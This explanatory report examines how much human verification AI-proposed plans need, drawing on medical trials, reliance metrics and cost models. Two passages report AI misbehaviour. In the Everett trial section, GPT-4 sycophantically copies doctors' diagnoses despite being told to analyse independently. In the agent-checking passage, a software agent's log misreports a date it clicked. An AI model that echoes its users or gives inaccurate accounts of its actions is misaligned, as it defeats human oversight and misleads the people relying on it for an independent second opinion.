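# How much human checking an AI-proposed plan needs before a person commits to it

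## What checking an AI-proposed plan involves

An AI-proposed plan is a decision or sequence of actions that an AI system recommends and a person may accept, change or reject. A hospital assistant may propose a treatment, a military planning tool may propose where to send aircraft, and a software agent may propose a series of commands to run on a computer. Deciding whether to commit to a plan takes verification effort, which is the time and attention a person spends testing the plan beforehand. How much effort a plan needs, what kind, and in what order are open questions in all three fields.

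*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that measures the harm in AI medical advice, uses an uncomplicated urinary tract infection as a simplified example. Suppose an AI system proposes ordering a urinalysis, with a culture if the result calls for one. It also proposes starting the antibiotic nitrofurantoin at 100 mg twice a day for five days and telling the patient which symptoms should bring her back. The doctor has to check this plan and decide whether to sign, change or reject it.

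### Five ways to check the plan

The quickest check is to read the plan for plausibility, which takes seconds. This is enough to stop an opioid prescription or a trip to the emergency room, both of which Wu and colleagues list as wrong for such a patient. It is much less effective when a wrong plan looks right. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online participants one AI-written moral judgement with its reasoning and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Agreement with the verdict was modestly correlated with detecting fewer errors (−0.29), and confident wording lowered detection further.

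The doctor can also check the information behind the plan. Nitrofurantoin suits a bladder infection in a patient whose kidneys work. If the record lacks a recent kidney test, or the patient has a fever and back pain that nobody recorded, the plan follows correctly from incomplete facts. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried to prompt this sort of check in 214 people reviewing AI plans for writing tasks. One group had to name the assumption behind a step of the plan, another had to imagine the most critical step failing, a third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". People who named assumptions accepted flawed plans less often than people who imagined failures, but they did not do significantly better than the control group. In a model that adjusted for differences between participants and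 tasks, they had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group, so the evidence for this prompt is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

Testing each step is slower. Is 100 mg the right dose, and are five days enough? Does the patient give the urine sample before she takes the first tablet? (An antibiotic can stop the bacteria from growing in the culture.)

The doctor can instead put the proposal aside, work out her own plan from the record and the patient, and compare the two. This saves her little work compared with planning without the AI, but it gives her a chance of noticing what the proposal lacks, which is hard to do by reading only the steps it contains.

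Finally, she can ask a colleague, though the value of a second opinion depends on what the colleague has already seen. In routine breast cancer screening, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, double reading typically means two independent interpretations, with arbitration if they differ. A second reader who can see the first reader's marks is not giving an independent interpretation. People can also put too much weight on agreement. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which human teams gave an answer and then saw suggestions from two AI systems. When one system repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, teams passed over the correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

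### Who judges first

The doctor can do any of this checking before or after she forms her own opinion. In an AI-first workflow, the person sees the AI's proposal before forming a judgement, so the nitrofurantoin plan is already on the screen when the doctor opens the record. In a human-first workflow, the person records a judgement before seeing the AI's proposal, so the software displays its plan only after the doctor has typed in hers. In independent combination, the person and the AI judge without seeing each other's answer, and a fixed rule merges the two. For the urinary infection, the rule might be that the doctor's prescription stands if both plans treat with an accepted antibiotic, and that a second doctor decides if only one plan includes treatment. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* describes such an arrangement for photographs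 of the back of the eye, in which the AI and a specialist read separately and disagreements go to arbitration. This cut the specialists' reading load and kept diagnostic performance comparable in selected settings.

Medical papers use other names for these orders. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) calls AI a "first opinion" or a "second opinion". Radiologists call AI a "concurrent reader" if its results are displayed while they interpret the scan, and a "second reader" if they switch it on afterwards. Both terms appear in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging.

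The order matters because of two psychological effects. Anchoring means that the first answer a person sees influences their later judgement. A doctor who has read "nitrofurantoin" may adjust the dose and never ask whether this is a bladder infection. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The doctor may skip the question about fever because she believes the software has dealt with it. A colleague's opinion can anchor her just as a machine's can, and a doctor's opinion can also anchor the machine. Everett and colleagues found that when clinicians entered their diagnoses first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis reproduced them far more often than when the AI went first. Keeping the two opinions independent therefore also requires keeping the doctor's answer out of the software's input.

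Most laboratory evidence comes from studies in which people answer before seeing the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used this order. Researchers need the first answer to tell whether the advice changed it. Twenty of the 22 also recruited novices, so their results may not carry over to doctors or officers.

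### Counting the errors

Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI proposal, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. The ten invented cases below follow a doctor in a human-first workflow who finally commits to either her own plan or the AI's.

| Case | Doctor's own plan | AI's plan | Doctor commits to | Final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | AI's | right |
| 2 | right | right | AI's | right |
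| 3 | right | right | AI's | right |
| 4 | wrong | right | AI's | right |
| 5 | wrong | right | AI's | right |
| 6 | wrong | right | her own | wrong |
| 7 | right | wrong | her own | right |
| 8 | right | wrong | her own | right |
| 9 | right | wrong | AI's | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | AI's | wrong |

The AI's plan is wrong in four cases (7 to 10) and the doctor accepts it in two of them, so her overreliance rate is 2/4, or 50%. The AI's plan is right in the other six cases and she rejects it once, so her underreliance rate is 1/6, or about 17%. The final plan is right in seven of the ten cases. Raees and Papangelis describe an older convention that counts case 10 as overreliance and a newer one that leaves it out, because the doctor had no right answer of her own to abandon. Under the newer convention her overreliance rate is 1/3, or about 33%, so rates from different papers are not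 always comparable.

The doctor and the AI would each have scored six alone, but together they score seven. Doing better together than either would alone is called complementary performance, and it has also happened with real teams. In the trivia tournaments of Gor and colleagues, the human teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI suggestion was right 59.4% of the time, and the final answers were right 81.7% of the time. However, the organisers had asked for questions on which human and machine strengths would complement each other, and they may not do so in everyday work.

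A little algebra shows how fragile the gain is. Let *a* be the share of AI plans that are right, *o* the overreliance rate and *u* the underreliance rate. Assume, as in the table, that the doctor replaces a rejected wrong plan with a right one and a rejected right plan with a wrong one. Then

team accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

The team beats the AI alone only if the share of cases where the doctor corrects the AI's error, (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*), exceeds the share where she spoils a good plan, *au*. At the table's rates, the two shares are equal when the AI is right 75% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor's habits stay the same, the team is right only 80% of the time. Her habits would probably shift as she got used to the better system, but not necessarily by the right amount.

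### Why a plan is harder to check than an answer

Unlike a trivia answer, a plan has several steps, and Ghosh and colleagues point out that the reviewer has to judge whether the whole approach is suitable as well as whether the outcome looks right. If each step of a six-step plan has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole plan has only about a 74% chance of being right. Ghosh and colleagues sort the possible faults into four kinds, illustrated here with the urinary infection: an incorrect step (the opioid), a superfluous step (an unnecessary scan), steps in the wrong order (tablet before urine sample), and a missing step (nobody tells the patient when to come back).

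Missing steps are the worst errors for a reviewer because they can cause severe harm and are hard to notice. Wu and colleagues tested 24 AI systems on consultations that generalist doctors send to specialists. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The automatic grader often scored a step as missing when the text only implied it, so that share may be somewhat inflated. In a study by Park and colleagues, participants read explanations of moral judgements and flagged an error in 69% of those with a planted contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, and only 39% of those with an omission. They also flagged 15.5% of the explanations that had no errors, so some of that 39% is presumably guesswork. A doctor reading a treatment plan may well do better, but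 she also has to notice something that isn't on the page.

Several plans may also be acceptable. The specialists who graded cases for Wu and colleagues could mark options as equivalent, such as two antibiotics that would both work. A doctor who compares the AI's plan with her own has to decide which differences are mistakes and which are preferences. If she treats every difference as a mistake, her underreliance will rise. Armed forces make the choice among alternatives an explicit step, in which a staff prepares several candidate plans, called courses of action, and the commander picks one.

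A person can check a plan's result only after committing to the plan. This is tolerable when the work can be undone. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes people who let a software agent finish, looked at the final screen, and went back through the steps only if something was off. They then corrected the faulty step and had the agent redo the rest. In one travel-booking task, the agent's log recorded a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th selected. Reading the plan beforehand could not have caught this error. However, a patient who has taken five days of the wrong antibiotic cannot undo it. Waiting to commit also has risks. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, doing nothing carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

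A better display of the steps doesn't necessarily make checking more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Catching errors and fixing responsibility

The doctor's signature is an approval point, a moment when the system stops and waits for a person to say yes or no. It gives her a chance to catch an error, and it also settles who answers for the outcome. In *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list correction and accountability as separate roles for the human, along with others such as slowing the process down ("friction") and merely being present (the "warm body"). They want policymakers to regulate the whole system of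 person and machine, because adding a person does not by itself ensure that any of these roles is fulfilled.

An experiment with mock jurors separates two purposes of checking, catching errors and protecting the checker from liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that researchers gave 282 people a hypothetical malpractice case. An AI system had correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist found no bleeding and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after the flag. Nearly 75% of jurors held that the single reading fell short of the duty of care, against 53% for the double reading, though the patient's injury was the same. Because the scenario fixed the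 miss in advance, the experiment does not show whether a second reading catches more bleeds in practice, only that jurors are less likely to fault the radiologist when it doesn't. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, described the trade-off to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, as longer reading time against lower liability.

A checking procedure can also catch errors well but leave it unclear who is responsible. A rule that merges two independent plans, for example, might catch more errors than a tired doctor's review, yet leave a patient's lawyer unsure whose decision it was. The legal duties of the person who signs are a separate question, and they may not match the checks that catch the most errors.

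### The positions in dispute

The oldest advice is that the person should make their own judgment before seeing the AI's plan. A doctor who has already written down "fever, possible kidney infection" is less easily anchored by the plan, and she can check it against her own list for missing steps. But people also defend what they have written down, as the trivia teams did when an AI agreed with them.

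Others hold that reviewing the AI's proposal first works as well as having the person form a judgment first, and is faster. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall diagnostic score between the two orders, although their trial was too small to detect a modest one. If the two work equally well, the extra minutes of the human-first workflow have no benefit except perhaps legal protection.

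Some evidence suggests that human review can lower a plan's accuracy. In a randomised study of 101 physicians by Wu and colleagues, the physicians did better with an AI assistant than without one, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations that the assistant had given them. If they had adopted all of these, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the assistant's. In the meta-analysis *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that clinicians with AI did not consistently beat the AI alone, though they called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. These results don't mean that doctors should sign plans unread, but they make it unsafe to assume that a human check can only help.

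The last position is that checking should vary with the stakes, since time spent checking a routine prescription is taken from somebody else. People already do some of this unprompted. Raees and Papangelis cite work in which people relied less blindly on AI when a correct answer was worth more to them. But people have to know the stakes before they start checking, and the urinary infection looks routine until somebody asks about the fever.

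## When another minute of checking is worth its cost

A reviewer who wants to match her checking to the stakes needs a rule for when to stop. The obvious rule is to stop when another minute of checking would, on average, save less than that minute is worth. A small model with invented numbers illustrates where that point lies.

### The break-even formula

Suppose an AI-proposed plan has a flaw with probability *p*. A reviewer who checks it for *t* minutes finds the flaw, if there is one, with probability 1 − e^(−λ*t*), where λ stands for how good she is at finding flaws of this kind. At λ = 0.1, ten minutes give her a 63% chance and twenty minutes an 86% chance, so the second ten minutes add much less than the first. Catching the flaw saves *S* dollars, and each minute costs *k* dollars. The expected cost of checking for *t* minutes is then

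*pS*e^(−λ*t*) + *kt*.

The first term is the loss from flaws she misses and the second is her time. Another minute shrinks the first term at a rate of λ*pS*e^(−λ*t*) and adds *k* to the second. Checking pays for as long as that rate exceeds *k*, and the two are equal at

*t*\* = ln(λ*pS*/*k*)/λ.

If λ*pS* is at most *k*, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the best time is zero.

If *p* = 0.1, *S* = $1,000, λ = 0.1 and *k* = $2 a minute ($120 an hour), the first minute of checking saves about $10. After about 16 minutes, the saving per minute falls to $2, which is what her time costs, so she should stop. By then she has an 80% chance of having caught a flaw if there is one, and 2% of plans are still flawed when they go ahead. Checking has cut the expected cost from $100 to $52, of which $32 is her time.

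| Situation | *p* | *S* | *k* | Best checking time | Plans still flawed when executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | $1,000 | $2 | 16 minutes | 2% |
| Time pressure | 10% | $1,000 | $5 | 7 minutes | 5% |
| More reliable AI | 2% | $1,000 | $2 | none | 2% |
| More reliable AI, higher stakes | 2% | $10,000 | $2 | 23 minutes | 0.2% |

Time pressure raises *k*, because the minutes are taken from something more urgent. At $5 a minute, she should stop after 7 minutes and accept that 5% of plans will be flawed. (Real people may not adjust their checking so precisely, and researchers have measured how time pressure affects puzzle solvers.) With a more reliable AI, λ*pS* is exactly $2, so checking isn't worth its cost. But if a missed flaw costs ten times as much, she should spend 23 minutes checking a plan that is 98% likely to be fine, which is longer than she should spend on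 the much less reliable plan in the first row.

The first and third rows end with the same share of flawed plans because, whenever checking is worthwhile at all, the share still flawed at the best stopping time is *k*/(λ*S*), which doesn't depend on *p*. If the AI improves, a reviewer who follows the formula checks less and lets as many flaws through as before, so the improvement saves her time but doesn't make the executed plans safer. They become safer only if the AI's error rate falls below *k*/(λ*S*), if she gets better at finding flaws, or if her time costs less relative to the damage.

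The checker also has to know *S* before using the formula, and the urinary infection looks routine until somebody asks about the fever. Suppose the AI is right 98% of the time, and 5% of the cases that look like $1,000 cases are really $10,000 cases. The average stake is then $1,450, and the best checking time rises from zero to nearly 4 minutes. For the urinary infection, asking about fever would be a better use of those minutes than a general read-through, because the answer separates the cases that need 23 minutes of checking from those that need none.

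### What the formula leaves out

This model assumes that checking never does harm, but real reviewers sometimes reject or damage sound advice, as the physicians in the study by Wu and colleagues did. If each minute of checking has a 1 in 500 chance of spoiling a sound plan, at a loss of $1,000, then in the starting case every minute costs about $1.80 more. That is nearly as much as the reviewer's time costs, and it reduces the best checking time from 16 minutes to just under 10.

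The reviewer also rarely knows *p*. If she believes that 2% of plans are flawed when the true figure is 10%, she doesn't check at all, and her expected cost is $100 instead of $52. If she makes the opposite mistake, she spends 16 minutes checking a plan when she should have skipped the check, and her expected cost is $36 instead of $20. With these numbers, trusting the AI too much adds three times as much to her expected cost as trusting it too little. The formula also ignores what she can learn while checking. If she finds a wrong dose in the first line, she has good reason to raise her estimate of *p* for the rest of the plan.

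The assumption that a reviewer with enough time will find any flaw is the most optimistic one, because some flaws are invisible to a given reviewer however long she looks. A missing step may well be one of them. Suppose that 40% of the flaws in the starting case are like this. The best checking time falls to 11 minutes, because the reviewer can find fewer flaws, and 6% of plans are still flawed when they go ahead. A second reviewer with the same blind spot, who also spends 11 minutes, brings this down to 4.7%, and no number of such reviewers can get it below 4%. A second reviewer whose blind spots are unrelated to the first's would bring it to 3.6%. A hospital that pays for a second check should therefore care more about whether the second reviewer has different blind spots than about how long she spends.

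### When the checker does not bear the loss

So far, the person who spends time checking has also borne the losses. Inside an institution, that person usually doesn't bear all of them. If the reviewer in the starting case bears only $200 of the $1,000 loss, she does best by not checking at all, although 16 minutes of checking would be best for the hospital.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a fuller model around this gap. Their worker chooses *d*, the probability of handing a task to the AI, and *s*, the effort she puts into verifying what comes back. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. In slightly simplified notation, her cost is

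(1 − *d*)*W* + *d*[*A* + *V*(*s*) + (1 − *a*)φ(*s*)*W*].

Here *W* is the cost of doing the task by hand, *A* is the cost of running the AI (usually close to zero) and *V*(*s*) is the cost of verifying. The last term is the cost of corrections. The AI is wrong with probability 1 − *a*, the worker notices with probability φ(*s*), and she then pays *W* to redo the work. If *h* is her own chance of getting the task right, the chance of a correct final result is

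(1 − *d*)*h* + *d*[*a* + (1 − *a*)φ(*s*)*h*].

One of the forms that Huang and colleagues use for φ is the curve from the break-even formula, 1 − e^(−α*s*), where α is the worker's reliability as a checker. They also split the simpler model's *S* into parts. The value of catching an error is the difference in value between success and failure, times the chance that the worker's own attempt succeeds, minus the cost of that attempt. As in the simpler model, their success function has no false alarms, so checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one. They also assume that the redone work is independent of the AI's output, which rules out anchoring.

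Because the worker's payoff is linear in *d*, she does best at one extreme of *d* or the other. Depending on her abilities, she does all the work herself, gives it all to the AI and checks the output, or gives it all to the AI without checking. A small change in her abilities or in the AI can abruptly switch her from one of these to another.

Her best verification effort first rises with her reliability as a checker and then falls. A very poor checker finds so little that checking isn't worth the trouble, and a very good one finds most errors quickly. The break-even formula behaves in the same way. With the other numbers from the starting case, the best time is zero at λ = 0.02, peaks at about 18 minutes near λ = 0.054, and drops to about 6 minutes at λ = 0.5. A manager who sees a very short review therefore can't tell from its length whether the reviewer is excellent or has given up. (One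 proof in the paper assumes that effort never falls as reliability rises, which contradicts the authors' own worked example. The result still holds, because they assume separately that better checkers detect more errors, and spending less effort only lowers the cost.)

Huang and colleagues' main prediction is that AI raises worker quality, meaning the value of the worker's choices to the institution, for good checkers and can lower it for poor ones. In the paper's main example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the institution, which also bears 30% of the worker's effort costs.

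Suppose a task takes a worker 2 units of effort by hand. If she gives it to the AI and doesn't read the result, the success rate falls by ten points. She loses 1.4 units but saves 2, so she gains, while the institution loses 2.6 and saves 0.6. She does this if her reliability α is below about 0.17, and her quality falls from 6.9 to 4.9. If α is between about 0.17 and 0.38, she checks the AI's work, but the institution is still worse off than it would be without the AI. If α is 1, she checks, catches 59% of the AI's errors and gets 80% of tasks right, and her quality rises to 8.6. In each case she is responding to her own losses and effort, not being lazy or biased.

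In this model, some improvements to the worker or the AI make results worse. A faster worker, whose manual cost is 1.25 units, works by hand when her α is below about 0.25. Training that raises her α just above this makes delegating with a check worthwhile for her, but the institution is worse off until her α reaches about 0.38. Similarly, if the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a poor checker whose manual cost is 1 unit stops working by hand and passes on the AI's output unread, and her success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

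Huang and colleagues also try a fixed limit on the worker's time, which, unlike a high price per minute, rules some choices out altogether. Some people who would have worked by hand no longer can, and the poor checkers among them delegate without checking. Workers who overestimate the AI also delegate too much, while those who underestimate it avoid some of the harm but miss some of the gains. An institution that can observe verification can pay for it directly, which in the model shrinks the range of workers whose quality falls.

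All of this follows from assumptions, and the paper's one use of real data doesn't test them. Huang and colleagues estimate the model's quantities for one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. A reading counted as right only if it matched the experts on all 14 findings. The clinician was right 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% with the AI, while taking about a third less time per case with it. The AI alone was right 36.8% of the time. They infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. But the clinician with the AI got 15 cases right and the AI alone got 14, so that estimate rests on a difference of one case. They present the exercise as a way to connect data to the model and don't claim that it validates anything.

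### Plans that a machine can check

A cheap automatic test reduces checking time and missed flaws more than a diligent reviewer can. In the starting case, a test that raised λ from 0.1 to 1.6 would cut the best checking time from 16 minutes to under 3, and the share of plans still flawed after checking from 2% to about 0.1%.

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) asks how much human effort AI-assisted work needs as tasks get longer, and how much automatic checks reduce it. He treats a task as a series of decisions, a fraction ν of which are novel, meaning the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants. Verifiability, *v*, measures from 0 to 1 how far a machine can check whether the result is correct. Without automatic checks, a person has to inspect at least a fixed share of the output, so a plan twice as long takes twice as long to verify. Tests or formal proofs can remove this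 burden.

For his simulations Liang uses the following formula for human effort per decision, where specifying one novel decision costs 1:

ν(1 − 0.8*v*) + 0.05(1 − *v*) + 0.02.

In the formula, 0.8 is the share of errors the AI corrects by itself when an automatic check is available, 0.05 is the cost of human inspection, and 0.02 is a fixed coordination cost. The table applies the formula to Liang's four kinds of work, with ν set at 0.1 for routine work and 0.8 for novel work, and *v* set at 1 or 0.

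| Kind of work | Example | Human effort per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, machine-checkable | simple bug fixes | 4 |
| Routine, not machine-checkable | standard reports | 17 |
| Novel, machine-checkable | a new algorithm with a test suite | 18 |
| Novel, not machine-checkable | product strategy | 87 |

On these numbers, inventing something new takes about as much human effort as producing something routine, if a machine can check the invention but not the routine work. The treatment plan for a urinary infection is in the same category as the standard reports, because the doctor can't check it by running automated tests.

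The estimated benefit for novel work may be too large, though, because the formula cuts the whole novelty term by up to 80% when a check is available. Liang argues elsewhere in the paper that a check doesn't reduce the effort of specifying what one wants, since knowing whether an answer is correct doesn't tell a person what the correct answer is. If specification takes as much effort with a check as without one, effort on the novel, machine-checkable work is 82 rather than 18, and the test suite saves almost nothing. The simulations can't show which figure is right, because they only calculate what follows from the assumptions.

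Liang also calculates how often a person has to check the work during a long task. Suppose she wants at least an 80% chance that the steps between checks contain no error. If each step is right 95% of the time, she has to check every 4 steps. If each step is right 99% of the time, she can check every 22. Deciding where to interrupt a software agent is a separate problem with its own model.

### A proof that took longer to review than to produce

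Mathematics should be close to the best case for automatic checking, but even there review can take up most of the time. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) describes one such case. AdaBoost is a machine-learning method that combines many weak prediction rules and reweights its training examples after every round. In 2012 three researchers asked whether the weights always settle into a repeating cycle. Wang found a counterexample, using GPT-5.4 Pro to produce the technical arguments and Claude Opus 4.6 to criticise them and suggest directions.

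Producing it took roughly two weeks and more than a hundred queries. Verifying it took over a month. The paper's log covers 131 timed responses from GPT-5.4 Pro, which add up to 64 hours and 4 minutes:

| Activity | Prompts | GPT-5.4 Pro response time |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration and failed attempts | 45 | 18 h 53 min |
| Construction and refinement | 67 | 32 h 41 min |
| Verification | 21 | 12 h 30 min |

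These hours include only the model's response time, and Wang doesn't report how many hours people spent reviewing. The comparison between two weeks and a month is in calendar time and comes from a single project. Still, the log shows that machine time can be a misleading measure of checking. Verification took only a fifth of the machine time, while the human review lasted longer than all the work before it.

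The review took so long even though a computer did much of the checking. A program verifies sixteen groups of finite calculations in exact arithmetic, and a second program repeats the main ones with different software. But the two share a specification and some code, so a mistake in the specification would pass both. People also had to check that the calculations imply the theorem. The AI systems criticised the proof repeatedly in fresh conversations, which removed some false claims but missed gaps that human experts later found. Wang blames the length of the review mainly on gaps and ambiguities in how the model presented its argument, but still considers the review far less work than finding the proof unaided.

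Some of this effort was avoidable. Later conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra cut the counterexample from 10^30 training examples to 2,500 and halved the number of regions to check, so the proof's next reviewer has less to do.

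## Doctors who see the AI's diagnosis before or after giving their own

Huang and colleagues' model of delegation leaves out anchoring. If anchoring is strong in practice, a doctor should do better by writing down her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Everett and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial and found no such advantage. If anything, the doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first did slightly better, though this may be partly because of how the software handled the other doctors' answers.

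### How the trial worked

The trial included 70 US-licensed physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Thirty-nine were residents, who are still in specialist training. Between December 2024 and January 2025, each joined a one-hour online session and worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. Each case included the patient's history, examination and laboratory results. The doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps, such as further tests.

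The AI was GPT-4 with a long set of standing instructions and no extra training. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently, then compare its diagnoses with the doctor's in a table that marked agreements and disagreements and commented on each diagnosis. The doctor could then discuss the case with it.

Twenty-seven doctors worked AI-first. They pasted the case into the software at the start and could use its analysis while forming their answers. The other 43 worked human-first. They answered using conventional resources such as Google and UpToDate, a medical reference site, then pasted in the case and their answers. After reading the AI's analysis and its comparison with theirs, they kept or revised their original answers. The groups completed 254 cases, 108 AI-first and 146 human-first.

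Physicians who didn't know whose answers they were reading graded each case out of 19 points. A doctor could earn 3 points for plausible diagnoses, 12 for the findings for and against them, 2 for the final diagnosis and 2 for the next steps. The score therefore mostly measures how well the doctor sets out her reasoning, rather than what she concludes or would do next.

### Where the scores come from

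| Who answered | Average score | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% | first answers of the 43 human-first doctors |
| Doctors working human-first | 82% | final answers of the same 43 doctors |
| Doctors working AI-first | 85% | final answers of the 27 AI-first doctors |
| AI alone | 87% | 30 analyses taken from AI-first sessions |

The trial had no separate control group. The 75% comes from the answers that the human-first doctors gave before they saw the AI's analysis, so the rise to 82% is a before-and-after change in the same doctors on the same cases. Doctors might improve just by looking at a hard case a second time, or they might put less effort into a first answer that they expect to revise. Either effect would make the AI look more useful than it is. The second effect is probably small, because doctors in an earlier trial had a median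 score of 74% on the same cases without expecting any AI help.

The AI-first doctors scored ten points above the baseline, which compares their final answers with the initial answers of other doctors. The researchers assigned doctors to the two groups at random, but what they randomised was the order in which doctors used the AI. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about whether doctors should use it at all.

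The paper also gives two figures for the AI alone. The results give an average of 87%, while the abstract gives 90%, which matches the median of 89.5%. Because the abstract lists this figure alongside the doctors' averages, the AI seems to lead the AI-first doctors by five points, but the gap between averages is two points. Neither group of doctors differed significantly from the AI alone, though the comparison is rough because there were only 30 AI answers. The graders also counted only the first three of the AI's seven suggested next steps, although its instructions hadn't asked it to rank them.

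### What the order changed

AI-first doctors scored 3.0 points higher overall than human-first doctors (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues had planned only enough cases to detect a 10-point difference. The interval is compatible with a sizeable AI-first advantage but not with a human-first advantage of much more than two points, at least with this software. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, because the researchers assigned whole sessions of up to five doctors to one order or the other and didn't adjust their analysis for this.

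On the final diagnosis and next steps, AI-first doctors scored 8.9 percentage points higher (interval 1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point per case. This gap matters more than the overall one because these answers are the closest to a plan that somebody would carry out. But the evidence for it is weaker, because it was one of several secondary comparisons and the researchers used a simpler test for it than for the overall score.

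Doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first took an average of 631 seconds per case, and doctors who gave their own first took 688. This difference wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis. It grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers removed six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions. All six were in the group that gave their own diagnosis first, so removing them undid some of the balance that randomisation had created.

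The extra minute hardly matters when choosing between the two orders. At the break-even example's rate of $2 a minute, the 57 seconds added by the human-first order cost $1.90. If a wrong plan costs $1,000, the human-first order would recover that cost by preventing one wrong plan in about every 530 cases. The trial was far too small to show whether it prevents that many.

The human-first order records what doctors thought before they saw the AI's analysis, so the researchers could count the cases that got worse. After the doctors saw the analysis, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, by a total of 102 points, and fell in 12 cases (8% of the total), by 13 points. On this evidence the AI did much more good than harm, although a single lost point could mean a missed diagnosis. The AI made some cases worse in the AI-first group too, probably, but nobody can count them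 without a first answer to compare.

Seeing the AI's recommendations made almost all the doctors more confident, 96% of one group and 97% of the other. Of the 43 human-first doctors, 14 never asked the AI a question or challenged it, but all 14 still changed at least one answer. Some doctors did check the details. One AI-first participant noticed that the AI had described a patient as having a fever when the temperature in the case was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The AI's reply immediately acknowledged the error.

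*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that earlier research on diagnostic software also favours early advice, with suggestions improving accuracy significantly if doctors see them before forming a hypothesis but helping little afterwards. Radiology studies, however, have found that people reading the images anchor on AI findings they see first. Early advice influences doctors more, so whether it helps or harms depends on how often it is right.

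### When the AI copies the doctor

In the human-first order, the AI receives the doctor's answers before it writes anything. GPT-4 was told to finish its own analysis before considering them, but the person running the sessions suspected that it wasn't doing so. Everett and colleagues so examined 58 cases, 29 from each order, all based on two of the six patients. They compared the AI's supposedly independent analysis with the diagnoses that human-first doctors had given for the same patient.

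All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis in 48% of the human-first cases (14 cases) and 3% of the AI-first cases (1 case). For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of human-first cases and 24% of AI-first cases. The AI in the AI-first cases had not seen the doctors' answers, so those figures indicate how often a complete match happens by itself. The researchers thought of this comparison only after the trial and used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether two phrases meant the same thing, but a gap of 14 cases to 1 is hard to attribute to chance.

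Part of the explanation is that a language model generates text from everything in its input, including anything it has been told to ignore. Everett and colleagues also suggest sycophancy, the tendency of these models to agree with their users, as a cause. Developers train the models on people's ratings of their answers, and people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

The AI listed five diagnoses, so it could repeat the doctor's three and still add two of its own. But those three places might have gone to possibilities she hadn't considered, which are the main reason to want a second opinion. Copying also makes agreement less informative. An AI that hasn't seen her list rarely arrives at the same three diagnoses, so a match is some evidence for them, but it is very little evidence if the AI has seen her list, because matches then happen about half the time.

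The result on order is harder to interpret because AI-first doctors read an analysis that GPT-4 had based on the case alone, while human-first doctors read one based partly on their own answers. The 8.9-point gap could come from doctors sticking to their first answers, from GPT-4's analysis being biased toward those answers, or from chance. To separate the first two explanations, a hospital or research team could run the AI on the case alone, store the result, and show it to the doctor only after she has answered. This would take the doctor no extra time. Everett and colleagues didn't test it, so their trial can't show that forming an opinion first is a mistake.

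### Why access to GPT-4 didn't help in 2023

Everett and colleagues built their software because of a disappointing earlier result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 25 doctors had access to ordinary GPT-4 through ChatGPT and another 25 had only conventional resources. Everett and colleagues later used the same cases and scoring. The median score was 76% for the doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for the others. The estimated difference was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8, so a useful benefit remained possible. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

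Many of the doctors may never have seen an answer as good as the ones that scored 92%, so the results don't show that they ignored excellent answers. The doctors wrote their own questions to the chatbot and could use it as much or as little as they liked. For the test of GPT-4 alone, the researchers refined a prompt over several rounds and entered the whole case with all the questions. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting, through training or ready-made prompts, could help.

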